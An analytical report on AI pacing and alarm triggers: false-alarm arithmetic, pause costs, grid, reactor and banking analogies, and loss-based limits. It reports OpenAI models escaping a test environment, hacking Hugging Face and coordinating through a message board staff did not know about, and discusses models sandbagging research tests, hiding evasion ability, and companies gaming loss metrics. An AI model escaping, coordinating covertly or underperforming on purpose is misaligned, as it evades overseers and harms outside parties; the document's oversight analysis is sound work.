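Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real. That share depends heavily on how common dangerous jumps are. If 10% of models made one, 67% of alarms would be real, and if 0.5% did, only 8% would be. There have been too few frontier models to estimate the true frequency.

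An alarm that is probably false can still justify a pause. Let C be the cost of a pause and L the loss from a dangerous jump that the developer misses. If a pause would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a dangerous jump, multiplied by L, exceeds C. If that chance is 27% after an alarm, L must be more than about 3.7 times C. If it is 2% without an alarm, L must be more than 50 times C. Both multiples double if a pause prevents only half the loss.

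### What a pause costs

OpenAI's pause in summer 2026 is the best public example of the cost of stopping training. In July, the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other services. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI later told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone. Because the pause followed a real break-in, it does not show how often a developer would stop training unnecessarily.

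The direct cost is unknown, as OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" to its frontier research but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the hack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, excluding the pause. As a rough illustration, if a training run uses 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million. If the delayed model would have earned $10 million a day, the company would also lose $140 million in sales, bringing the total to about $207 million. With these invented prices, and with 27% of alarms real, pausing at every alarm would pay off if a missed jump in capabilities caused more than about $770 million in damage.

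A company can use idle processors for other work, which lowers the estimate, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and product work during its pause. But some work took longer than two weeks to restart, which raises the estimate. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload separately before letting it resume, and some needed changes first. In mid-August, many of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

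Losing ground to competitors may worry companies more. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development. The petition acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. A single pause would set a company back only slightly. At the old slope on Anthropic's index, two weeks of progress adds about half a point, far less than the error in one model's score. But a company that paused for two weeks at each of 13 false alarms would fall about half a year behind.

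Some of this cost falls only on the developer. If a customer switches to a rival during a pause, the rival gains the revenue the developer loses, so society loses less than the developer does, unless the rival is less careful. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore set its alarm threshold too high, especially because it doesn't bear all the harm from a missed jump. Altman has publicly rejected this kind of reasoning, telling TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

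False alarms also make staff more likely to ignore real ones. In the example above, almost three in four alarms are false. If engineers started dismissing one real alarm in five, the share of dangerous jumps that led to action would fall from 90% to 72%, and the number missed per 1,000 models would rise from two to almost six. A stricter test that caught only 80% of dangerous jumps would miss only four if staff acted on every real alarm. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, because no developer has published how its staff respond to repeated capability alarms.

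### What a missed change costs

The July incident also shows the harm that late detection can cause. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving each other notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. OpenAI had closely monitored only the workloads it considered riskiest. An alarm when the first notes appeared would have given the company months to respond. It eventually had to pause anyway, after outside companies had already suffered break-ins.

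This failure to notice behavior is a different problem from a capability jump, but it still suggests that L should include the developer's losses from a later emergency pause as well as the harm to others. If a missed jump would lead to an equally long pause anyway, the developer's only extra losses from stopping early come from pauses for false alarms.

At the other extreme, no plausible pause would do as much damage as a pandemic or the loss of a national power grid. If missing a jump could realistically lead to such an outcome, L is thousands of times C, and even a test whose alarms are mostly false is worth acting on. For smaller harms, such as a contained break-in at one company, the same false alarm rate could be too high. Developers should therefore set different thresholds for different benchmarks, and accept many more false alarms from tests of biological weapons skills than from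 tests of ordinary fraud.

### Graded responses

A developer can respond to an alarm by repeating the test before deciding whether to pause, preferably with different questions and a different grader. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it confirms on average 16.2 of the 18 real alarms and 2.45 of the 49 false ones. Pausing only for confirmed alarms means about 19 pauses per 1,000 models instead of 67, and 87% of those pauses are for real jumps.

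The second test also clears 1.8 dangerous models, which raises the number missed from 2 to 3.8. If a repeat costs 1% as much as a pause, the totals are:

- **Pause at the first alarm:** 67C + 2L
- **Repeat, then pause if confirmed:** 19.3C + 3.8L

Repeating the test before pausing is better as long as L is less than about 26 times C. If L is larger, the developer should pause at the first alarm and run the second test during the pause. The second test helps less if it shares a flaw with the first. If half of the false alarms recurred because both tests used the same faulty answer key, only 40% of confirmed alarms would be real.

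Models that the first test flags and the second clears still need attention. Of the 48 such models, 1.8 are dangerous on average, or almost 4%. That is twice the rate among all models and far above the 0.2% among models that never set off an alarm.

Two intermediate steps suit such cases. The developer can hold the checkpoint while training continues, storing it securely and not releasing it or widening internal access to it. This is much less disruptive than a pause, but the developer must still deal with the newer, more capable checkpoints. The developer can also inform an outside evaluator, who has no release date to protect and may have tests that the company lacks. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace took eleven weeks, so an outside review is better suited to a possible acceleration than to a jump within a training run. In the earlier induction-head example, the alarm would come about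 nine days before the ability appeared, so even a three-day repeat test would use up a third of the warning.

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses such a sequence to detect dangerous behavior during training. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

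This default puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If staff ignore an alert, nobody has shown it to be false, so the rule requires a pause. Tired staff could still dismiss alerts too quickly, so the developer would need to check a sample of dismissals later. The system also uses compute whether or not an alarm ever fires. OpenAI estimates this at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

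A capability alarm could follow the same steps over days instead of minutes, with a deadline for each. Without deadlines, a developer could keep repeating a test until the model passed. If a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and the developer accepts the first passing result, the chance that the model passes rises from 10% with one attempt to 27% with three.

### Requiring both alarms or either

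A developer with a level trigger and a rate trigger has to decide how they work together. If each alarm catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and their errors are independent, the same 1,000 models give:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm alone | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Act on either | 19.8 | 96 | 17% |
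| Act only on both | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |

The two triggers respond to different paths to danger, so requiring both to fire can miss many dangerous models. Suppose half of the 20 dangerous models reached that point slowly. The rate alarm would flag those ten only by chance, 5% of the time. Requiring both triggers would then catch fewer than nine of the 20, while acting on either would still catch 19.

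The level alarm can also be late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modeled how far a model can pass a danger threshold before tests show it. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have detected the crossing once the model is d points past the threshold is

1 − e^(−rd)

where r is the tests' sensitivity per point. With r = 0.2, the chance is 63% at five points and 86% at ten. If no test covers the first ten points above the threshold, the chance stays at zero until the model has used up nearly all of a 10.5-point buffer. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never overstate a model's abilities, so their model covers missed dangers and not false alarms. A rate alarm can help with such a gap, because rapid gains on ordinary benchmarks may show up before anyone has written the missing danger test.

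These differences suggest giving each alarm its own consequence. A level alarm alone should require the safeguards for that level. A rate alarm alone should lead to more frequent testing and an earlier start on safeguards. Pausing immediately is most justified when both alarms fire, because the model is then near the danger and approaching it quickly.

A developer can also merge the two into a single trigger that moves with speed. Under the buffer condition from earlier, it would act when

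C + r(T + P) > danger level

where C is now the capability score, r is its yearly growth, and T + P is nine months, as before. If danger begins at 130.5, this rule fires at 120 when growth is 14 points a year and at 109.5 when growth is 28. A model at 60 growing at either rate would not set it off.

Under the combined rule, noise in the slope estimate also shifts the trigger point. With two models three months apart, the standard error of the slope was 11 points a year. An error of that size moves the trigger point by about eight points, which is most of the original buffer. Measuring the slope over a full year cuts the error in the trigger point to about two points, but the estimate then lags behind changes in growth. Six months after growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the one-year slope would still be 21, and the trigger point would be about 115 instead of 109.5. The developer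 could use the higher of the recent and one-year slopes. This would produce more false alarms, which is acceptable if the first response is only to repeat the test.

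## Rate triggers in reactors, power grids and banking

Rate triggers are too new in AI to have much of a track record. Nuclear plants and electricity grids have used them for decades, and bank regulators have had a related rule since 2010.

### Reactors

A reactor's power is proportional to its neutron flux, the flow of neutrons through the core. Pressurized-water reactors of the Westinghouse design shut down automatically, or trip, when the flux gets too high. Many also trip when it rises or falls too fast.

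The trip on a fast rise protects against the sudden ejection of a control rod, which makes power surge. If the reactor is running at half power, its output must more than double before a level trip at 109% of rated power fires, but a rate trip can fire within the first few percentage points of the rise. The trip on a fast fall protects against a rod dropping into the core, which lowers power and so doesn't set off a high-power trip. If automatic controls then withdraw other rods to restore total power, part of the core can run too hot.

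The Trojan plant in Oregon had a trip for rapid falls in power, set at 5% of rated power with a time constant of two seconds. Such circuits usually compare the current power with a slightly delayed copy, so a sudden drop of more than 5% trips the reactor at once, but a steady decline trips it only if it is faster than 5/2 = 2.5% of rated power per second. In reply to a letter of April 1982, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, noted that the trip was already in place and allowed Trojan to lift temporary restrictions on its rod controls for any fuel cycle in which a dropped-rod analysis gave acceptable results.

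Other plants have sought to remove this trip. A filing released by the NRC (2008) describes a plan to delete it at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee and a commitment to complete a successful dropped-rod analysis. The plan suggests that engineers can give up a rate trigger when they can calculate what would happen without it. It is not evidence that the trip was too sensitive, because the NRC's summary doesn't mention needless shutdowns.

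### The British power cut of 2019

Britain's grid offers much better evidence about false alarms. It runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. Small generators, such as solar farms, must shut down if a fault cuts them off from the main grid. Frequency usually changes quickly in such an isolated area, so many of these generators have relays that disconnect them when they detect a rapid change. The relays were traditionally set to trip at 0.125 Hz per second.

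However, the frequency of the whole grid also changes quickly when a large power station fails. The initial rate is

df/dt = f₀ΔP/(2E)

where f₀ is 50 Hz, ΔP is the lost power and E is the energy stored in spinning machines, called inertia. At 200 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, a loss of 1,000 megawatts (MW) is enough to reach the old relay setting. At 102, a loss of 510 MW is enough. As wind and solar power replace heavy spinning turbines, a fixed rate threshold becomes easier to cross even though nobody has changed it.

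On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by the company then operating the grid, gives this sequence of losses:

| Source | Power lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators with relays that react to a shift in the voltage wave | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
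| Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| Small generators with rate-of-change relays | 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
| First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | 1,691 MW |
| Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 MW | 1,878 MW |

The operator had 1,000 MW of automatic backup, enough to cover the loss of the largest single source. The backup stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, but then the first gas turbine failed. At 48.8 Hz, a level trigger cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid. All of them had power again within 45 minutes.

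The initial losses exceeded the backup before any rate relay fired, so the relays did not start the emergency. They may still have turned a near miss into a power cut. Without the 350 MW they disconnected, the total loss after the first gas turbine failed would have been 1,341 MW, less than the 1,481 MW loss at which the grid had just stabilized. Only a simulation could settle this, because the timing of the losses also matters.

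The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) put the loss from rate relays at 350–430 MW. It concluded that the relays had worked as intended but the losses were higher than expected, possibly because some generators had the wrong settings. These were still false alarms, given what the relays are meant to detect. The Energy Networks Association's *The Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme* (2019), a presentation to generator owners, says the relays should operate only if a generator has become isolated. It also warns that needless disconnections make the frequency fall further, which can lead to a power cut.

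Level triggers also caused problems that day. National Grid ESO reported that about 60 trains shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and half of them needed a technician to restart them. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee reported that another 200 MW of small generation unexpectedly disconnected at the same level.

### Making the relays less sensitive

The industry already knew about the problem and had changed the settings on larger generators by 2018. A program to change them on smaller generators began in 2019. The new setting is 1 Hz per second, eight times the old one, and the relay must wait half a second before disconnecting the generator. The delay filters out brief disturbances, much as requiring two alarms in a row does in a training run.

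Keeping the old relays was expensive. MacIver (2021) notes in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* that their threshold set a practical limit on how fast the operator could let the frequency change. According to the Energy Networks Association, the operator spent more than £100 million in 2018 on limiting the size of large losses or adding inertia. About 50,000 sites with a total capacity of 15,000 MW needed new settings. The association expected to pay £1,000 to £4,000 per relay. With one relay at each site, the total would be £50 million to £200 million, or at most about two years of spending at the 2018 rate.

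The energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) recommended reviewing the program's timetable and giving operators a better real-time view of small generators. Electricity North West, a regional network company, gives September 2022 as the deadline for existing generators. As a test of the program's success, National Grid ESO wanted to show that rate relays would disconnect less generation than they had in the 9 August power cut.

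On current figures, it would pass that test if similar conditions recurred. The *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026), from the operator's successor, NESO, estimates that at most 126 MW of capacity still has the 0.125 setting, including a safety margin and sites whose changes nobody has formally reported. NESO now recommends lowering the grid's minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigawatt-seconds, which it expects to save up to £96 million a year with almost no added risk. At that level, it would take a loss of about 4,100 MW to reach the new relay setting.

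### The credit gap

Bank regulators face a slower danger. Lending often grows unusually fast for years before a banking crisis. Under the Basel III rules, national authorities can therefore require banks to build up extra capital during a credit boom and let them use it when losses arrive. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives authorities a common starting point, which one proposal for AI oversight has since taken as a model:

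gap = (credit/GDP × 100) − long-term trend

If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the suggested buffer is zero. Between 2 and 10 points, it rises in a straight line to 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets. At 6 points, for example, it is 1.25%.

This is closer to a jump rule than a rate rule because it measures distance from a trend. The committee considered using credit growth but preferred the gap, partly because growth rates swing more from quarter to quarter. A trigger based on Anthropic's capability index could likewise use either distance from the old trend line or the slope ratio.

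The thresholds also allow for preparation time. Banks get up to 12 months to raise the capital, so the committee wanted the gap to pass the lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis. In Britain, the gap first passed it in the third quarter of 2004, at 2.8 points, three years before the crisis began. It reached 10 points two years later.

The committee's table of 24 past crises allows a rough count of how often the guide would have given a warning. The average gap over the year before each crisis was above 2 points in:

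- all nine of the most severe crises
- seven of nine other crises with domestic causes
- three of six crises that came mainly from exposure to other countries

Germany's gap, for instance, averaged −11 points in the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007, because the bad loans were abroad. In the late 1990s the gap was high, and German banks later came under severe strain but avoided a full crisis, so that signal was partly a false alarm. This record probably makes the guide look more reliable than it is, since the committee chose the thresholds by looking at past crises, including these.

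The guide is also poor at signaling when to release the buffer. Britain's gap kept rising after the crisis began and reached 23.8 points in early 2009, partly because GDP was falling. Under a mechanical rule, banks would have had to hold the maximum buffer just when they needed to use it. The committee therefore tells authorities to use judgment and release the capital promptly when stress appears.

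### Readings that later changed

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, tested the gap on US data from 1980 to 2010. They compared the reading that each quarter's data would have given at the time with the reading from the full history. Using the committee's preferred method of estimating the trend, they found:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical size of the revision (root mean square) | 5.4 points |
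| Revision within the first year | 1.5 points |
| Real-time gap had the wrong sign | 27% of quarters |
| Real-time readings in the top tenth that stayed there | 40% |
| Final readings in the top tenth that were also there in real time | 91% |

Between the two thresholds, an error of 5.4 points changes the suggested buffer by 1.7% of risk-weighted assets, which is most of the maximum buffer. The last two rows show that the gap often gave false alarms but rarely missed a period that later looked excessive. Waiting a year would not have helped much, because most of the revision came after that, when banks would already have had to raise the capital.

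The estimates of the gap between credit and its trend changed mainly because the trend is hardest to estimate at its latest point, when nobody yet knows whether a recent rise in credit will last. If credit stays high, the trend is revised upward and the earlier gap shrinks. Corrections to the underlying statistics had little effect.

Edge and Meisenzahl also estimated how much a false alarm would reduce bank lending. Several versions of the gap wrongly signaled excess credit at the end of 2001, and an extra capital requirement of two percentage points at that time would have cut lending by $45 billion to $141 billion. With the larger reduction, lending would have shrunk over the following year, as it did in the credit crunches after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09. The researchers did not measure the requirement's benefits, and they acknowledged that authorities using judgment might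 not have imposed it during a recession.

Others defend the guide. Giese found that the gap had provided advance warning of past British crises and that Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism did not appear important for Britain. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but calls the gap a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. These findings are compatible with the US results because the committee's historical test calculated trends only from earlier observations. The gap can therefore tend to be high before a crisis even if statisticians later revise the trend.

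Regulators also have a way to rely on it less. According to current guidance from the BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee, authorities may keep a buffer above zero in normal times and release it after a sudden shock, including one unrelated to credit.

### What carries over to AI

The main difference is how well each field can measure and interpret a change:

| Field | Frequency of readings | Link between readings and danger |
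|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Continuous | Reactor physics and analysis of specific faults |
| Power grids | 20 a second for the fastest backup services | A known equation, checked against real disturbances |
| Bank credit | Quarterly, with British data going back to 1963 | A statistical pattern across past crises |
| Frontier AI | A new model every few months | No established formula |

After a major disturbance in March 2025, NESO closely reproduced the grid's recorded frequency with its simulation, so it can estimate what a new relay setting would do before anyone installs it. An AI developer can't calculate how much harm a doubling in the pace of progress would cause, or choose a threshold by simulating past AI catastrophes. It also can't yet remove a rate trigger, as happened at Watts Bar, because an analysis has shown that the system is safe without it.

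Of the three fields, banking is the most similar to frontier AI, but AI developers have much less data. Bank regulators had decades of quarterly figures and still struggled to identify the current trend, whereas Anthropic fitted one baseline to eight models. A developer can avoid some revisions by fixing its baseline in advance. It should also record the trigger's reading at the time of each decision, because redrawing the trend line with later models can make an old decision look better or worse than it was.

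The grid relays had a problem that better measurement alone would not solve. A fast fall in frequency could mean that a generator was isolated and had to disconnect, or that a distant power station had failed and the grid needed the generator to keep running. Rapid progress in AI can also have several causes, and a developer needs evidence about which one is at work before choosing a response that suits only one of them.

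It also matters who depends on the system that a trigger shuts down. Pausing a training run resembles tripping a reactor, since it stops the process that might be dangerous. Automatically withdrawing a released model is more like disconnecting a generator. If security teams were using the model to defend against an attack, withdrawing it could make the emergency worse, especially if several developers had adopted the same threshold and withdrew their models at the same time. Developers could therefore automate training pauses more safely than withdrawals of widely used models.

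## Pacing limits based on training loss and other measures

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools for pacing, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

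The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

The statement contains no measure of pace, so neither governments nor rival companies could tell whether a company had slowed down.

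### Loss as a shared measure

Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. He made the proposal on 22 November, twelve days after Anthropic said it had met its own speed threshold. As a first step, he published OpenAI's figures, although they let competitors see where the company stands.

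A model that predicts text well can also compress it. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that storing a fragment of text to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if p was 1/2 and ten bits if it was 1/1,024. A lower loss therefore means a smaller file. Perplexity expresses loss as a number of choices. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity equals e^loss, so a loss of 0.99 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

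OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the third model and GPT-3.5 split the text into tokens the same way, the third model would compress the code into 23% less space.

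Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. He therefore proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He left the first limit for the industry to set.

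### Controlling speed with levels

Although the purpose is to control speed, each common limit is a level trigger. Speed depends on how far apart the limits are and how long the milestones take:

average pace = distance between limits / time between milestones

If the loss limits are 0.05 apart and each milestone takes a year to reach, loss can fall by no more than 0.05 a year on average. OpenAI's loss has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, so the company would cover each step in about four months and then wait eight months for the next milestone.

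This design avoids the worst measurement problem of a rate trigger, which is having to estimate a slope from a handful of models. Developers can also forecast loss well from smaller models, so they could change a planned run before it crossed a limit. The rule also ties the growth of capability to the growth of control. If monitoring research stalls, pretraining does too, but if that research goes well, the limits barely constrain developers.

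However, nothing limits the speed within a step. A 0.05 step in loss is safe only if no dangerous ability appears partway through it, and nobody knows how to choose steps with that property. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The milestones have a similar problem, because companies that want to continue would have a reason to declare a new monitoring method good enough.

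### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's figures show a much sharper acceleration than any capability index. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to the published models and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

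A rule based on the slope of this curve would have triggered by a wide margin, but the cause might have been a company catching up. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research at once. This explanation doesn't require AI to have contributed. gw doesn't claim to have proved it, but considers it the default against which other explanations should be judged.

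The test data could also exaggerate the change. If newer models train on more code, they will predict code better without improving as much elsewhere. Patel and Han (2026) rejected loss on a fixed dataset for this reason when they compared training recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Changes in data are too large to ignore, since they found that in small models, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model design improved it 3.7-fold.

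Neither the Epoch index nor a second index called MCI shows the break. METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain the discrepancy, but it presents this only as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until this is settled, whether OpenAI appears to have accelerated depends largely on whether progress is measured by loss or by an index.

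### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan published the company's loss curve in return. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a curve running from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above that of Anthropic's best released model. Outsiders had never seen the company's internal progress in this form. They can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, because each company tests on its own code.

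*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits, because it falls when developers find more efficient methods. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a compute limit at that level would have missed them.

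Kaplan nevertheless sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and limiting it would push them toward a riskier kind of training.

### Why loss leaves out reinforcement learning

Developers measure pretraining loss on the raw model, before reinforcement learning begins, so the measurement misses anything the model learns afterward. Measuring the finished model's loss would not fix this. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a programming problem from 2% to 90%. The model has learned to plan, check its work and choose better solutions, but it may be no better at predicting the next fragment of someone else's code. The loss test also gives it no chance to reason before each prediction.

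Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is about 19 months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

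Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a loss limit would leave untouched. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch's index to a formula with two inputs, the loss of the raw model and the release date:

score = a + b × loss + 6.9 × years

Among models with equal loss, scores therefore rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed loss (95% interval 35–75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. At that slower pace, a 10.5-point safety buffer would last 18 months instead of nine and a half.

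The estimate may not apply to the leading companies, whose methods differ. It also comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. If a limit prevented that, they would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, and the remaining half would probably speed up.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out this weakness before Pachocki's proposal, warning that governments were writing rules around the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's curve supports that warning for the following months, since loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the company's models improved greatly. Pretraining then began to advance again, a change that a rule based only on reinforcement learning would have missed.

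### Making loss look worse

Under a limit, a company wants its loss to look high. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that changes to training or the test format can raise the measured loss without weakening the model, so a company could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing.

A developer could train its model to give a tenth of its probability to a dummy fragment that never occurs in real text. Every real fragment would then get 10% less probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.805. When customers use the model, the developer could block the dummy fragment and recover the original probabilities. In Ivanov's more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

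An auditor who could examine the model would find either trick quickly. A model that performs badly only on files laid out like the test files would be harder to catch. The auditor could briefly train the raw model on similar files and measure the loss again, since a real lack of ability should not disappear after a few examples. No regulator has tried this, and it would require access that companies rarely give.

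Comparisons of loss can mislead even when companies report it honestly. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more fragments than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per fragment. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-character passage is 175 units, a company that divides the passage into 250 fragments reports a loss of 0.70, while one that divides it into 350 reports 0.50 and looks much closer to the limit. A company could also appear further from the limit by switching to longer fragments, since dividing the passage into 200 would raise the reported loss to 0.875. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the problem. Ivanov used a measure of this kind and got much the same result whether he tested models on code, web pages or other text.

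### More than one measure

Kaplan's third objection is that companies obeying the limit would invest more in reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also relays Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Those methods would be ready when the limit moved, so the next step could be unusually fast.

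Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with three other quantities: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is close to Pachocki's proposal, whose common limits already allowed for "other measurements". Anthropic says it will share data with OpenAI and others. In the table above, a rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 140 would have stopped GPT-4.5 for its loss and o1 and o3 for their capability scores.

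Combining measures makes evasion harder, since a company would have to disguise both the training loss and the finished model's abilities. But the capability score has its own weaknesses. For example, benchmarks saturate, and scores change with every refit. The ability to evade monitoring is probably the measure closest to Pachocki's milestones, but a model that is good at evasion may also be good at hiding that ability during the test.

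Kaplan suggests combining these measures with Amodei's idea that developers wait for a period after training a powerful new model before using it to build stronger AI. A group of AI forecasters had worked out a very similar rule four months earlier.

### Four ways to pace US developers

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four options the US government could impose without waiting for an international agreement. The group recommends starting with the simplest and moving toward the more demanding ones, but using either the second or the third, not both.

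| Option | Requirement | When it slows progress most |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | Whenever the government imposes it |
| Compute shares | For example, at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Early |
| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Late |
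| Risk ceiling | Independent assessors must find that a company's risk is below a set limit | Late, if the assessors are right |

The timing matters because the group expects the most dangerous period to come after AI has automated much of AI research. An extra month is also more useful then, since better models can help with safety research and with government.

### Pauses and compute shares

A government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. The companies would keep their revenue but have no compute left for training. A company that expected the pause could generate training data beforehand, and its staff could keep making models cheaper to run. The group accepts these weaknesses because it intends the pause only as a stopgap.

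With shares of 70% and 25%, the remaining 5% could go to improving capabilities. One way around the rule is for a customer to use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer. The group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would rely on whistleblowers and on auditors with the same access as employees.

The second way is to label capability research as safety research, and the two overlap so much that a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. The proposed answer is to make companies publish the code and results. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow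 some redactions, and raise the share if the results are useful.

Auditors would also measure the capability of internal models, for instance with Epoch's index and some private benchmarks, and adjust the shares if progress were too fast. Tying the shares to the speed of progress would give companies a new reason to cheat, and a company could train its models to do badly on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could detect this by fine-tuning the models on such tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs that it had trained models to underperform.

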